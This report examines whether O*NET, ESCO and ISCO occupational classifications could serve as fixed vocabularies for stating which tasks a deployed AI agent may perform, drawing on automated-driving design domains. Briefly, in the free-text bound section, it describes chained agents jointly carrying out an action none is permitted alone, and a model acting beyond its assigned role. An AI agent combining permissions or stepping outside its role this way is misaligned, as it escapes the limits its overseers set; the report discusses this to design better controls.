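# Occupational task classifications as vocabularies for stating what AI agents may do

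## Why would a limit on an AI agent need a fixed vocabulary of tasks?

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps toward a goal, using tools such as files, browsers or business systems. The term has no standard definition, as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out, but agents built on large language models work in much the same way. At each step the model either replies to the user or calls a tool, which may be another program's interface, a command line or a second agent. The tool's output is added to the text the model reads before choosing the next step. Because the model chooses which tool to call, when to call it and what inputs to give it, nobody writes the sequence of steps in advance. An organisation therefore has to describe an agent's limits by stating what work the agent may do, since it cannot list the steps.

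A deployment bound states the tasks and conditions within which an AI agent may operate in one deployment. Organisations today mostly write these bounds in free text. Lists of work with fixed terms already exist because governments need them to describe human jobs. O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is a database of US occupations and their tasks that the Department of Labor sponsors, largely for career guidance and personnel work. The European Commission built ESCO, a multilingual classification of skills and occupations, to help match people with jobs across borders. ISCO, the International Labour Organization's classification of occupations, gives statistical offices common groups for comparing labour data between countries. Whether these lists could also limit software depends on what a bound has to do, which car engineers have been thinking about for longer than anyone who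 deploys AI agents.

### The model from automated driving

Most automated driving systems cannot drive everywhere, so the manufacturer states an operational design domain (ODD). FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These conditions may concern weather, geography, time of day, traffic or road features.

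ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard for writing these domains, provides terms grouped under scenery (roads, junctions and other fixed things), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as traffic. A manufacturer picks road types from a list that includes motorways, distributor roads and parking spaces, and sets speed limits for them. Some terms are defined numerically, such as light rain, which is less than 2.5 mm an hour. Conditions can also depend on one another. For example, a vehicle may be allowed to travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. On the road, the system compares its surroundings with the stated domain. If it is about to leave the domain, it should hand over to a person, drop to a reduced mode or bring itself to a minimal-risk condition.

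Shared terms also let two parties compare what they have written. ASAM, a non-profit body that writes technical standards for the car industry, gives an example in its concept paper for OpenODD, a machine-readable format for ODDs. A city describes its street conditions and a manufacturer describes its vehicle, both in the same vocabulary. The vehicle's top speed is 50 km/h and the city's traffic reaches 60, which is not necessarily a problem. But the vehicle cannot cope with cyclists, dense traffic, fog or snow, and the city has all four, so the vehicle is not allowed to drive itself there.

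The car industry has struggled to agree on terms for the operational design domain (ODD). Shakeri (2024) writes in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* that earlier definitions of the ODD relied on ambiguous terms and caused numerous misunderstandings. ASAM released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025), but at the association's 2026 seminar Andreas Richter, a Volkswagen engineer, was still urging colleagues to agree on the same terms, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Tasks are also harder to define than driving conditions, because an instrument can measure the rate of rainfall but there is no unit for "reviewing a contract."

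In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) apply the ODD to AI agents. They find it insufficient on its own because an agent's possible actions range far beyond carrying passengers, so they have the deployer also state how autonomous the agent is, which classes of action it may take, and what controls surround it.

### A bound written in free text

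The Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), from the playbook *AI Agents in Action* (2026), shows how far current practice has come. The World Economic Forum published the playbook in May with the consultancy Capgemini. Each profile is the written authorisation for one agent system in one workflow, so a company that uses the same agent technology in two workflows may need two profiles.

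Each profile has seven sections. In section A, the company that adopts the agent records the agent's identity, mission and scope. Section B describes the setting: the workflow, users, systems, classes of data and jurisdictions. Section C sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and assigns a checkpoint and an approver to every action with serious consequences. In section D, engineers explain how access controls and other mechanisms enforce those limits. Section E holds the test evidence and the thresholds an agent must meet before it gains more authority. Section F is a running record of monitoring, incidents and changes, and section G contains the approvals and the timetable for renewing them.

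This instrument is thorough, but it leaves the writer to define the tasks. The Forum tells adopters to specify "which tasks are in scope and which are explicitly out of scope", without giving them a list of tasks to choose from or a rule for wording them. Section A counts as complete once the mission, boundaries, escalation triggers and named owner have formal approval. That approval shows that people inside the organisation agreed to the wording, but little about how an outsider would read it. The shared definitions that the Forum wants organisations to adopt are of governance concepts such as autonomy, authority and consequential events. Its kinds of authority (read, write, execute, communicate, transact) come closer to describing the work, but permission to "write" could cover both filing a meeting note and altering a supplier's bank details.

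Suppose one department authorises an agent to "support accounts payable" and another authorises one to "handle supplier invoices". Whether either agent may change a supplier's bank details depends on who reads the wording. A limit is over-inclusive if it permits work its author did not mean to allow, and under-inclusive if it leaves out work the author did mean to allow. Free text makes both errors easy to make, and the author may not discover either until the agent acts.

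The difficulty grows when agents call other agents. Under the Forum's rule, an invoked agent works under the intersection of its own permissions and those of the agent that invoked it. Write P(A) for the set of tasks that agent A may perform and P(B) for agent B's set. When A invokes B, then B may perform only

P(A) ∩ P(B).

If agent A may check invoices and answer supplier queries, and agent B may check invoices and schedule payments, then while B works for A it may only check invoices. Any agent that B calls inherits this narrower limit, so authority can shrink along the chain but never grow. If the tasks are coded, a program can instantly find the ones both agents may do. If the limits are written in prose, somebody has to judge whether "reconciling supplier accounts" overlaps with "checking invoices", and make a similar judgement for each new pair of agents. Fixed terms would not remove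 every danger, however. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, a second constructs a transaction and a third submits it, so that together they carry out an action that none of them has permission to take alone.

The Forum expects the profile to eventually become machine-readable, so that software can track changes between versions and enforce limits while the agent runs. A free-text scope field makes this difficult, because software can detect that the wording changed but cannot reliably tell whether the permitted work did. Hsu and colleagues describe the same gap for banks and their supervisors, writing that no published standard specifies how to state what a deployed agent may do in a form that others can test. Each institution and vendor uses its own vocabulary, and regulators have little ability to compare one firm's agents with another's. At one bank,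 BNY, 20,000 employees are already building agents.

### What a vocabulary would have to provide

A controlled vocabulary is a maintained list of terms, each with an identifier and a fixed meaning, from which people must choose instead of writing freely. The idea comes from libraries and archives. The Society of American Archivists' *controlled vocabulary* entry describes such a list as mainly a way to help people find things in retrieval systems. A vocabulary used to limit an AI agent has to meet a higher standard, because a poor term may let the agent make a payment the limit was meant to prevent, whereas in a catalogue it makes a document hard to find.

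ASAM's concept paper is a useful model for that standard because its working group collected requirements from the people who would write, test and regulate ODDs, then grouped those requirements. With modest changes, the paper yields seven tests for a vocabulary of agent tasks.

| Test | What goes wrong in a bound without it | Nearest requirement in ASAM's concept paper |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifiers | A code comes to stand for other work, and an old bound changes meaning | Definitions that machines can read, query and exchange |
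| Clear definitions | Readers disagree about whether a task falls under a term | A binary boundary, with every situation either in or out |
| Hierarchy | A broad permission lets in unrelated work, or misses work it should contain | Inheritance, so that a rule for a class covers its sub-classes |
| Coverage | The work has no term, so nobody can allow it or forbid it by name | A vocabulary that users can extend |
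| Consistent coding | Two people give the same work different codes | Compulsory units, which leave less to judgement |
| Managed change | A new edition alters what an agent may do | Traceable additions and comparison of versions |
| Checkable terms | Nobody can tell from an agent's records whether it stayed inside | Attributes that engineers can measure and verify |

Even words that everyone thinks they understand need clear definitions. One example in ASAM's paper defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm an hour with droplets over 1 mm across, but elsewhere the paper uses a threshold of 7.6 mm from an industry lexicon. A vehicle barred from "heavy rain" could therefore be inside or outside its domain in the same shower, depending on which definition its maker had adopted.

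A hierarchy saves effort, but relying on it is safe only if each narrower entry really is a kind of the broader one. Under ISO's rule, whoever chooses a broad attribute must make sure that all its predefined sub-attributes also belong in the domain, even if they aren't mentioned. ASAM found that most existing driving taxonomies did not use a consistent relation between parent and child, and proposed that the relation should always mean "is a type of". A job classification might instead group tasks because the same workers perform them or because they require similar skills. A permission that covered everything under a heading in such a classification would allow some tasks only because of how they were grouped.

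The choice between what ASAM calls restrictive and permissive modes determines both how a limit treats things it does not mention and what happens when the vocabulary changes. Restrictive mode excludes anything the limit does not mention, while permissive mode includes anything in the vocabulary that the limit does not mention. If a later edition adds "cloudburst" to a list of rainfall types, a restrictive ODD still excludes cloudbursts, but a permissive one now includes them, although nobody has decided that the vehicle can cope. ASAM recommends that authors consider restrictive mode as the general setting, and the case for it looks at least as strong for AI agents. The drawback is that useful work for which the vocabulary has no term stays forbidden until someone adds one. ASAM accepts that no list of driving conditions can be exhaustive, and there is little reason to expect a list of tasks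 to be.

Consistent coding means that different people assign the same code to the same described work. It matters more for limits on tasks than for limits on driving, because people have to classify tasks, whereas instruments can measure conditions such as rainfall. Hsu and colleagues explicitly aim for two institutions describing the same deployment to produce the same description. Archivists have long faced the same problem, and the Society of American Archivists' entry quotes a 1992 remark that repeated empty searches may reflect inconsistent indexing.

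Checkable terms are even harder to provide. ISO requires anyone who writes an operational design domain to supply an objective measurement for every attribute, which a vehicle can then monitor. An agent leaves a record of tool calls, such as opening a file, changing a database row, or sending a message. A task term is checkable only if an observer can tell from this record whether the agent was performing that task.

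### Three uses that demand different precision

How strictly these tests apply depends on what an organisation wants the limit to do. Often it wants only to tell people what an agent is for. Staff need to know, for example, that the finance office's agent handles invoices and that questions about pensions should go elsewhere. A broad term works well for this, and if its scope is unclear, someone may send a question to the wrong place. Similar precision is enough for the purposes that O*NET OnLine's *OnLine Overview* lists for its database, which include career exploration and writing position descriptions.

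Comparing deployments also requires firms to classify work consistently. A supervisor who wants to know how many banks let agents handle customer complaints needs each bank to have used the same code for that work, from the same edition of the list. A crude category that every bank applies in the same way is more useful for this than a precise one that half of them overlook. Stable identifiers, consistent coding and managed changes to the list matter more than fine detail.

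Blocking actions is the most demanding use, because software must decide whether to allow each consequential step before the agent takes it. A description of the agent's role is not enough to make that decision. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do, the role it has been told to play and the authority it holds. A model told to act as a research analyst may still be able to construct a trading order and request its execution. Software therefore has to check the action at the point where it takes effect, without relying on the model to keep to its role.

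A task term can contribute to that control only after someone has translated it into permissions for particular tools and data, a job that section D of the Forum's profile assigns to engineers. Tasks rarely match permissions one to one. For example, an agent that may answer supplier queries needs to send e-mail, but the same e-mail tool would let it promise a refund or forward a customer list. To prevent this, the engineer must add conditions on recipients, amounts and records, which a list of tasks does not contain.

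## What do O*NET's tasks and work activities contain?

O*NET describes work at four levels, from single duties of one occupation up to activities that almost any job might include. The National Center for O*NET Development builds the database for the Department of Labor. The Center updates the data every quarter, with the main update in the third quarter. Release 31.0, the main update for 2026, came out in August.

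### Four levels of description

The lowest level consists of task statements, each of which describes one duty of one occupation. Release 31.0 has 18,838 of them, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*, the documentation for the file that holds them. Some occupations have none. The current list has 1,016 occupations, according to O*NET's *Occupation*, but O*NET's *Task* shows that only 923 had task statements in the previous release, 30.3, with about 20 each.

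A detailed work activity (DWA) groups similar task statements, often from several occupations. DWAs fall under intermediate work activities (IWAs), which fall under general work activities (GWAs) such as "Getting Information" or "Working with Computers". Release 31.0 has 2,087 DWAs, 332 IWAs and 41 GWAs, according to O*NET's *Element*.

The upper three levels form a strict tree. Every DWA belongs to exactly one IWA, and every IWA to exactly one GWA, according to O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs*. A program can therefore use a DWA's code to find its IWA and GWA without human judgement.

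Task statements fit the tree less neatly, because one statement may link to several DWAs. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* lists 24,087 such links in release 31.0. All 18,838 statements have at least one link, which leaves 5,249 extra links, so at least 13,589 statements (72%) have only one DWA. Two DWAs have no statements, according to the counts in O*NET's *TaskDWALinkage*, although the documentation describes every DWA as having several. The other 2,085 have between 11 and 12 statements on average.

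### One statement followed upward

O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* page lists 28 task statements for this occupation (code 43-3031.00). One comes close to what a company might want from an agent that checks supplier invoices: "Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information." *Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data*, a page on Singulariki, a website that republishes O*NET 30.3, shows the levels above this statement.

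| Level | Label | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information. | A Task ID, which is a plain whole number |
| DWA | Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data. | The IWA's code plus a number |
| IWA | Evaluate the quality or accuracy of data. | 4.A.2.a.2 plus a letter |
| GWA | Processing Information | 4.A.2.a.2 |

Codes at the upper three levels show where an activity sits in the tree. For example, the data dictionary from O*NET (2026) gives "Getting Information" the code 4.A.1.a.1. Beneath it, the IWA "Study details of artistic productions" is 4.A.1.a.1.a, and the DWA "Review art or design materials" is 4.A.1.a.1.a.1. A Task ID does not show where a task belongs, so a reader would have to look up Task 7550 to learn that it is a duty of survey researchers.

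The DWA in the invoice example covers 30 task statements from 17 occupations. Some closely resemble the bookkeeping task, such as a data entry keyer's duty to compare data with source documents. Others have less in common with it, such as a hotel desk clerk's duty to verify a guest's credit or a bank teller's duty to check that the cash in the vault is correct.

O*NET describes its links as connecting each DWA to the tasks and occupations "requiring that activity". This is a looser relation than the "is a type of" relation that ASAM proposed for driving conditions. For example, tellers cash cheques and pay out money after verifying signatures, amounts and account balances. This task is linked to a verification DWA because it requires verification, but paying out money is not a kind of verification. Such links suit a description of jobs, where readers want to know what a teller has to be able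 to do. However, if permission for an activity extended to its linked tasks, an agent permitted to verify these details would also be permitted to pay out money.

The relation higher in the tree looks closer to ASAM's. Verifying financial data is one way to evaluate whether data are accurate, and O*NET OnLine's definition of "Processing Information" includes "auditing, or verifying information or data".

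Neighbouring activities at these levels are hard to tell apart. Singulariki's *Evaluate the quality or accuracy of data* lists other detailed work activities (DWAs) under the same intermediate work activity, including "Verify accuracy of data", "Verify accuracy of records" and "Verify accuracy of financial information". Checking an invoice could fit all three, because an invoice is a record that contains financial data. The file that lists the DWAs gives their codes and labels but no definitions, so anyone choosing between them has to rely largely on the labels and the tasks linked to them.

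### How statements are written and rated

Occupational analysts draft task statements, and people who know the occupation then rate them. The Center usually surveys people who hold the job, whom it calls incumbents, but for some occupations it surveys occupational experts instead. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *ONET Supporting Statement* (2015), the Department uses experts only in cases such as small occupations scattered across many industries, or new ones that lack the employment data needed to draw a sample. The number of respondents can be small. For each of seven survey-research tasks sampled from an earlier edition of O*NET's *Task Statements*, 25 or 26 experts supplied the information.

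Respondents rate a task's relevance, importance and frequency. Relevance is the percentage who say the task is part of the job. Importance is the average rating on a five-point scale. For frequency, respondents choose one of seven categories, from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more".

The O*NET data dictionary includes the full results for one task of shuttle drivers and chauffeurs. All 66 people who answered the relevance question called the task relevant, and its mean importance was 4.84. About 83% of the 61 people who answered the frequency question chose "Daily", but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 96%.

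The Center uses relevance and importance to sort tasks into two types:

- A task is "Core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance is at least 3.0.
- A task is "Supplemental" if it has ratings but misses either threshold.

A task that 90% of respondents consider relevant is therefore supplemental if its mean importance is 2.8. A task that only half consider relevant is supplemental even if its mean importance is 5.

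The core and supplemental types describe how central a task is to an occupation, which has little to do with how much damage the task could cause. If only a few bookkeepers in every hundred are allowed to change a supplier's bank details, that task would fall below the relevance threshold and become supplemental, although a company might worry about it more than any other task on the list. Allowing an agent all the core tasks and withholding the supplemental ones would therefore misuse the ratings.

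Some statements belong to neither type because nobody has rated them. The data dictionary's examples include duties of cardiologists that analysts added in December 2025. Each rated task has nine rows in the ratings file, seven for the frequency categories and one each for relevance and importance. Release 31.0 has 165,780 rows, exactly enough for 18,420 tasks, which implies that 418 tasks, about 2% of the total, have no ratings. Software that reads the file has to allow for a missing type.

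Analysts link tasks to detailed work activities (DWAs) separately from the survey. The survey ratings are therefore evidence that people in an occupation perform a task, but not that they would agree with the activity an analyst assigned it to. Some of the links in the data dictionary's examples date from March 2014. For release 31.0, analysts updated the DWAs of 205 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

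Respondents also rate the general work activities directly, so the general activities in an occupation's profile need not follow from its task statements. O*NET OnLine lists "Resolving Conflicts and Negotiating with Others" for bookkeeping clerks, yet none of their 28 task statements mentions a complaint or a negotiation. A company that used the profile's general activities to limit what an agent may do could permit actions that none of the occupation's listed tasks explains.

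Workers help extend the list as well as rate it. An archived O*NET page from 2009 describes how survey respondents could propose tasks they felt were missing. Analysts now combine such feedback with research into new technologies and information from professional associations to write "emerging tasks", the Center's term for new or revised statements it proposes for future surveys. Release 31.0 has 338 of them. The emerging tasks file doesn't give these statements their own Task IDs. Its only Task ID column is for the older statement when the new one is a revision. An author who wanted to use an emerging task in a bound would have to copy its wording, which would bring back some of the problems of free text.

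### What the record of a task leaves out

A task's record contains the task statement, the Task ID, the task type, the number of people who supplied information, a date and the data source. It also links the task to an occupation, its ratings and its DWAs. O*NET provides no fields for the inputs a task needs, the tools a worker uses, the worker's authority, the limits on that authority or the consequences of a mistake.

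Some of this information appears in the wording, but not consistently. One bookkeeping statement mentions "specialized accounting software" and another mentions journals, ledgers or computers. A third, "Code documents according to company procedures", leaves the important rules in a manual that the database does not contain. Compliance with laws and company policies has its own statement, as if a clerk could perform it apart from the rest of the work.

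The gaps matter more when money is involved. The statement "Calculate and prepare checks for utilities, taxes, and other payments" gives no maximum amount and does not specify whether the clerk may sign or send the cheques. The invoice statement similarly does not cover what happens when an order and an invoice disagree. A clerk might hold the payment, correct the record or write to the supplier. An agent would need different access for each, and a company could reasonably allow one and forbid the other two.

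O*NET collects information about tools, authority and consequences for whole occupations rather than individual tasks. The bookkeeping page lists software such as QuickBooks, Microsoft Excel and several SAP products, without connecting any of them to particular tasks. It also reports that 34% of respondents had "limited freedom" to make decisions and that 42% said their decisions had "very important results" for co-workers or the company. These answers describe the job overall, so readers cannot tell from them whether the important results come from issuing invoices, preparing payroll or filing tax forms.

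The Center plans to expand this part of the database, which it calls work context, from 57 measures to 81. A technical report it announced in September 2026 adds subjects such as remote work, digital collaboration and electronic performance monitoring. These could help describe current work settings, but measures of an occupation's context would still not specify a task's spending limit or approver.

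These omissions are reasonable because somebody deciding whether to become a bookkeeper does not need to know the largest payment that one employer lets a clerk approve, and that amount differs between employers. A human clerk can learn it from a manager after starting the job, but the author of a deployment bound has to write it down beforehand.

### Why each statement belongs to one occupation

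O*NET's tasks are tied to occupations because of how it collects its data. Respondents rate a list of duties as part of their own occupation, so the ratings apply only to that occupation. For example, the importance of 4.1 that Singulariki gives the invoice-matching statement applies to bookkeeping clerks and would not be valid if the statement were attached to another job.

O*NET has separate task statements for similar work done in different occupations. One task for procurement clerks is to "Compare suppliers' bills with bids and purchase orders to verify accuracy." A broader task for file clerks includes processing accounts payable, reviewing invoices, collecting cash and issuing receipts. An agent that checks supplier invoices might be doing either task, and each has its own Task ID. If one company cites the procurement task and another cites the file clerk task, a program that compares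 only Task IDs will find no overlap between their agents.

The occupation can also clarify what a task sentence means. "Maintain inventory records" appears among the bookkeeping clerk's duties, where a reader would probably take it to mean entries in accounts. In a list of warehouse duties, the same words might suggest counting boxes. An AI agent has no occupation, so anyone who reuses the sentence to limit what an agent may do has to state that context separately.

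DWAs are better suited to reuse because they can apply to more than one occupation. The bookkeeping, procurement and file clerks' statements all link to "Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data", so a supervisor could find the corresponding agents with one code. But this label is less detailed, since it leaves out orders and invoices. It also covers only checking information, while the original duty includes recording it too.

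The Center treats the tasks linked to a DWA as illustrations rather than a complete definition. O*NET's *Competency Frameworks*, which include a file of the work activities, list them as "task examples". A DWA can therefore include work that no existing occupation's task statement describes, but a reader can only compare a new task with the examples and has no rule for deciding whether it belongs with them.

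### Licence, web addresses and formats

There are few legal or technical obstacles to using O*NET in a deployment bound. The downloadable database has a Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which allows anyone to copy and adapt it, including for commercial products, if they give credit. A company that edits the data must also disclose the edits and state that the Department has not approved, endorsed or tested them. O*NET recommends providing a list of the changes or a way to request one. A company could therefore add its own tasks and share the expanded list, though other users of O*NET would not recognise the new codes unless they adopted that list too. The licence does not automatically cover other material on the O*NET websites.

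Tasks and activities have permanent web addresses. O*NET's *Machine-Discoverable Data* describes more than a million resources that software can reach online, including occupations, skills and individual ratings. Each resource's identifier is also its web address, so a bound on an agent could link to the exact activity it permits. Earlier O*NET files kept addresses separate from codes. In the U.S. Department of Labor's *O*NET Content Model Worker Requirements* (1998), the entry for administrative knowledge has an address ending in a long string of letters and numbers, and its code, 2.C.1.b, is in another field.

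O*NET's addresses are permanent, but each leads to the latest version of a resource, and its web service likewise provides the latest database. Someone who follows a link two years after a company approved a bound may therefore find different wording. Codes can change too. O*NET's *DWA Reference* shows that "Review art or design materials" used to have the code 4.A.1.a.1.I01.D01. A bound should therefore include the release number and the wording as well as the link. A reader could then check both against the Center's archive of past releases.

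Before the summer of 2026, the data dictionary came in versions for Excel, plain text and three kinds of SQL database. The Center announced three more formats in July, probably CSV, JSON and RDF, judging by the list of downloads for O*NET 31.0. CSV is a simple table, and JSON is a text format that most programming languages can read.

RDF, the Resource Description Framework, stores information as statements that connect one thing to another. One statement might connect a task to a DWA, and another might connect that DWA to its IWA. A program can follow these connections upward to find every level that applies to the task. O*NET offers its RDF data in four formats: JSON-LD, Turtle, N-Triples and RDF/XML. All four contain the same connections, so the choice between them depends on which software a company uses. Some of this was possible before July, because the Center already published the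 hierarchy of work activities in JSON-LD. The new files cover the full database, including the ratings and the links from each task to its occupation.

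## What do ESCO and ISCO offer instead?

O*NET's smallest unit is a duty, while ISCO goes no finer than groups of similar jobs. ESCO combines a list of occupations with a separate list of the skills and knowledge that workers need. A company with offices in Lyon, Warsaw and Singapore might prefer either ISCO or ESCO to O*NET, because both are meant for use in more than one country.

### ISCO sorts whole jobs

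ISCO-08, the current version, has four levels, and each group's code begins with the code of the group above it. TSO's *International standard classification of occupations 2008*, a bookseller's page for the printed edition, gives the number of groups at each level.

| Level | Number of groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major group | 10 | 4 Clerical support workers |
| Sub-major group | 43 | 43 Numerical and material recording clerks |
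| Minor group | 130 | 431 Numerical clerks |
| Unit group | 436 | 4311 Accounting and bookkeeping clerks |

The ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007), which established this version, defines a job as the tasks and duties that one person performs or would perform. An occupation is a set of jobs whose main duties are very similar. Two jobs can therefore share a code even if their minor duties differ.

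ISCO compares jobs by skill level and skill specialisation. Skill level reflects how complex and varied the work is, and roughly follows the education a worker needs. Specialisation covers the field of knowledge, the tools and materials, and what the work produces. For example, World Of Taxonomy, a website that republishes ISCO, lists accountants in unit group 2411, bookkeepers in 3313 and bookkeeping clerks in 4311. All three work in the same field, but their codes differ in the first digit because their work requires different skill levels.

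This arrangement suits labour statistics better than permissions. A company that allowed an agent everything under code 43 would let it do the work of stock and transport clerks (minor group 432) but not the work of bookkeepers. How much schooling a person needs for a piece of work also has no clear bearing on whether a company should let an agent do it.

### One code for a bundle of duties

Each unit group has a definition with a short list of typical tasks. Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Unit Group 4311 Accounting And Bookkeeping Clerks* reproduces the ILO's text for the clerks in this example. They check figures and documents, run accounting software, classify and summarise financial data, and prepare and issue bills and invoices. Singapore's version of the group, on the careers website TUCareers, also lists compiling reports on matters such as accounts payable and profits.

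According to the definition, these clerks perform "any combination of routine calculating, posting and verifying duties", so 4311 can include both a clerk who only checks documents and one who spends the day issuing bills. This grouping is useful for a census, which needs to count them together. But a deployment bound that uses the code cannot distinguish an agent that may check invoices from one that may send them to customers.

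The ILO's text gives the tasks letters but no codes. An author could write "4311, task (a)", but software would have to find that task inside a paragraph. The World Health Organization's machine-readable edition, published for health data systems, gives each ISCO code a single text field for its definition. The Singaporean page replaces the letters with dashes, so a reference to task (a) would not match anything there.

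The lists also overlap. Checking the documents behind payments and receipts is a task in group 3313, which includes bookkeepers, and is close to the first task in group 4311. A human worker's other duties determine which code applies. For example, somebody who also prepares financial statements and supervises clerks belongs in 3313. An agent that only checks invoices has no other duties, so its code can't be chosen this way.

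A code one level up covers a larger bundle of tasks. TUCareers' *431-Numerical clerks* describes a minor group whose tasks include taking charge of cash transactions and, in some cases, paying wages. An author who shortened 4311 to 431 to allow a little more record-keeping would also let the agent handle money.

Even the four-digit code can differ between countries. Singapore's classification puts "Bookkeeper" under 4311, whereas ISCO puts bookkeepers in 3313. The ILO's resolution encourages countries to collect data that they can convert to ISCO, so they can keep their own classifications. A bound that cites 4311 therefore has to name the classification the code comes from.

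### ESCO's occupations and skills

The European Commission built ESCO's list of occupations on top of ISCO. The current classification has 3,039 occupations, according to the Commission's *Occupations* page, or about seven on average for each ISCO unit group. Each occupation belongs to exactly one unit group and is no broader than that group. In the Commission's *Implementation of ESCO*, the ISCO group for broadcasting and audiovisual technicians has the code 3521, the ESCO occupation "audio-visual technician" has 3521.1, and the narrower "sound operator" has 3521.1.11.

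The narrower occupations listed under a broader one may not cover all of its work. The European Commission's *ESCO handbook* (2017) gives the example of sommeliers, whose specialisms ESCO does not list in full. If an author permitted each listed specialism instead of the general occupation, the permission could omit some of the work without anyone noticing.

ESCO occupations are also less specific than the jobs in any one company. *Annex VI How to use ESCO for describing cultural creative skills profiles* describes them as generic profiles rather than job descriptions. They reflect what labour markets in different countries have in common. An ESCO occupation therefore has much the same weakness as an ISCO group, although it is narrower.

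The skills list is more promising because its entries are smaller than jobs. The European Commission's *Skills* page gives a total of 13,939 entries, covering both skills and knowledge. That count is from version 1.2.0 but also holds for version 1.2.1 of December 2025, because minor updates like this one neither add nor remove content (European Commission, *ESCO v1.2.1*, 2025).

ESCO defines a skill as the ability to apply knowledge and know-how to tasks and problems. Knowledge is the body of facts, principles, theories and practices in a field. In the handbook's example, a commercial pilot needs knowledge of "air transport law" and the skill to "execute flight plans". The Commission defines competence separately, as something broader than skill that includes acting independently in unfamiliar situations, but ESCO puts skills and competences under the same type.

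Entries have a description and sometimes a scope note that marks the concept's boundary. This is an advantage over O*NET's detailed work activities, whose file has labels but no definitions.

Each entry has one of four reusability levels, which show how widely it applies. The European Commission's *Skill reusability level* illustrates them as follows:

- Transversal entries, such as "work in teams", apply to a broad range of occupations and sectors.
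- Cross-sector entries, such as "animal welfare", apply in several sectors.
- Sector-specific entries, such as "monitor livestock", apply to more than one occupation within a sector.
- Occupation-specific entries, such as "milking operations", usually apply to one occupation and its specialisms.

Skills with a low reusability level are often usefully detailed. The handbook explains that "measure" is too abstract to link to the operator of a metal furnace, so ESCO's developers can write a more specific skill such as "measure furnace temperature". The more specific label would be a much better bound on an agent because it specifies what the agent may measure.

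ESCO links skills and knowledge to occupations as either essential or optional. Essential entries are usually relevant whatever the employer, country or setting, while optional ones depend on the particular job. For waiters, "serve beverages" is essential and "prepare flambéed dishes" is optional, although some restaurants might require it. Like O*NET's core and supplemental types, these links show what is typical of an occupation, not which work is safe to give to an AI agent.

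### How the skills hierarchy came about

The first full version of ESCO, published in 2017, had no hierarchy covering all its skills. The European Commission's *Skills hierarchy progress report* (2019), by David Hunter and Claudia Plaimauer, describes how they built one. They took the top two levels mainly from a Canadian glossary of skills. For the third level they used O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, some singly and others in combination. Only four of the 332 did not fit. One was "Care for plants or animals", because ESCO puts plants and animals in different categories.

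ESCO's skill groups are therefore closer to O*NET's activities than the word "skill" suggests. Groups in the draft such as "Processing information" and "Calculating and estimating" describe work in much the same way as O*NET does. The classification now has four parts (skills, knowledge, languages and transversal skills), and these borrowed groups are in the skills part.

Hunter and Plaimauer aimed to group skills that shared at least one of three things: the tools, the object of the work, or its function. Because one shared feature is enough, some groups are based on tools, such as "Using hand tools", and others on the object, such as "Tending plants and crops". Pruning a tree with shears could belong to either of these groups, but each skill can have only one place in the hierarchy. Someone who permits an AI agent to do the work in one group therefore has to check where the Commission put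 the skill to know whether it is included.

The skills caused more trouble. Different groups of sector experts had drafted them, and Hunter and Plaimauer found that some overlapped or were effectively the same, while others combined skills from different top-level categories. An evaluation on alphagov, a site for UK government digital projects, also criticised ESCO for skills that were not distinct enough. According to the European Commission's *ESCO v1.2* (2024), that later release updated more than 12,000 concepts. The improvements included removing duplicate terms and moving skills within the hierarchy.

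### One address in 28 languages

Every ESCO concept has a permanent web address as its identifier. The Commission may change a skill's number code after moving the skill to another group, so a bound should cite the address. Companies may download and reuse ESCO free of charge if they acknowledge the source and mark any changes.

The address stands for a concept, which can have different names in different languages. The handbook gives the example of a person who bakes and sells bread, called a "baker" in English and a "panadero" in Spanish. In each language, a concept has one preferred term and often several synonyms. No other concept of the same kind may use that preferred term. Dublin Core's *European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations* lists 28 languages: the 24 official languages of the EU plus Norwegian, Icelandic, Ukrainian and Arabic.

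For a company that works across Europe, this may be ESCO's greatest advantage. A manager in Warsaw and another in Lyon could approve the same permission in Polish and French, and a program could confirm that both had approved the same concept, though not that they understood it in the same way. The December 2025 update corrected translations after feedback from national authorities, so whoever writes a bound would be wise to store the label and description that each manager read.

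### Can a company give permission for an ability?

The three classifications describe different things, even when their wording is similar. For example, an O*NET task statement would describe serving drinks as something waiters do. ESCO's "serve beverages" is something a waiter must be able to do. ISCO's minor group 513, "Waiters and bartenders", is a group of jobs that involve serving drinks and many other tasks.

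A permission concerns an action, so a task is the most natural thing to permit. An agent has or lacks an ability whatever the company decides. For example, ESCO has an entry for understanding written Chinese. If a language model can read Chinese, leaving this skill out of a bound will not stop it from understanding a Chinese e-mail. The company can instead limit what the agent receives or does, by keeping such e-mails away from it or forbidding it to reply in Chinese.

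Many ESCO labels nevertheless work as permissions because they begin with a verb and name an object. "The agent may execute flight plans" and "the agent may measure furnace temperature" are both clear sentences. The reader ignores the word "ability" in ESCO's definition of a skill and treats the label as the name of an activity, which an observer could look for in the agent's records.

However, an entry can have a verb and still not set a usable limit. "Negotiate compromise" could cover arranging a meeting time or settling a lawsuit, since ESCO treats it as a transversal skill that applies almost anywhere. "Create working methodology", one of the entries the 2019 report found without a link to any occupation, could describe nearly any planning. "Finish project within budget" describes how well someone should do the work. No company would want to forbid that, so it belongs in a list of requirements.

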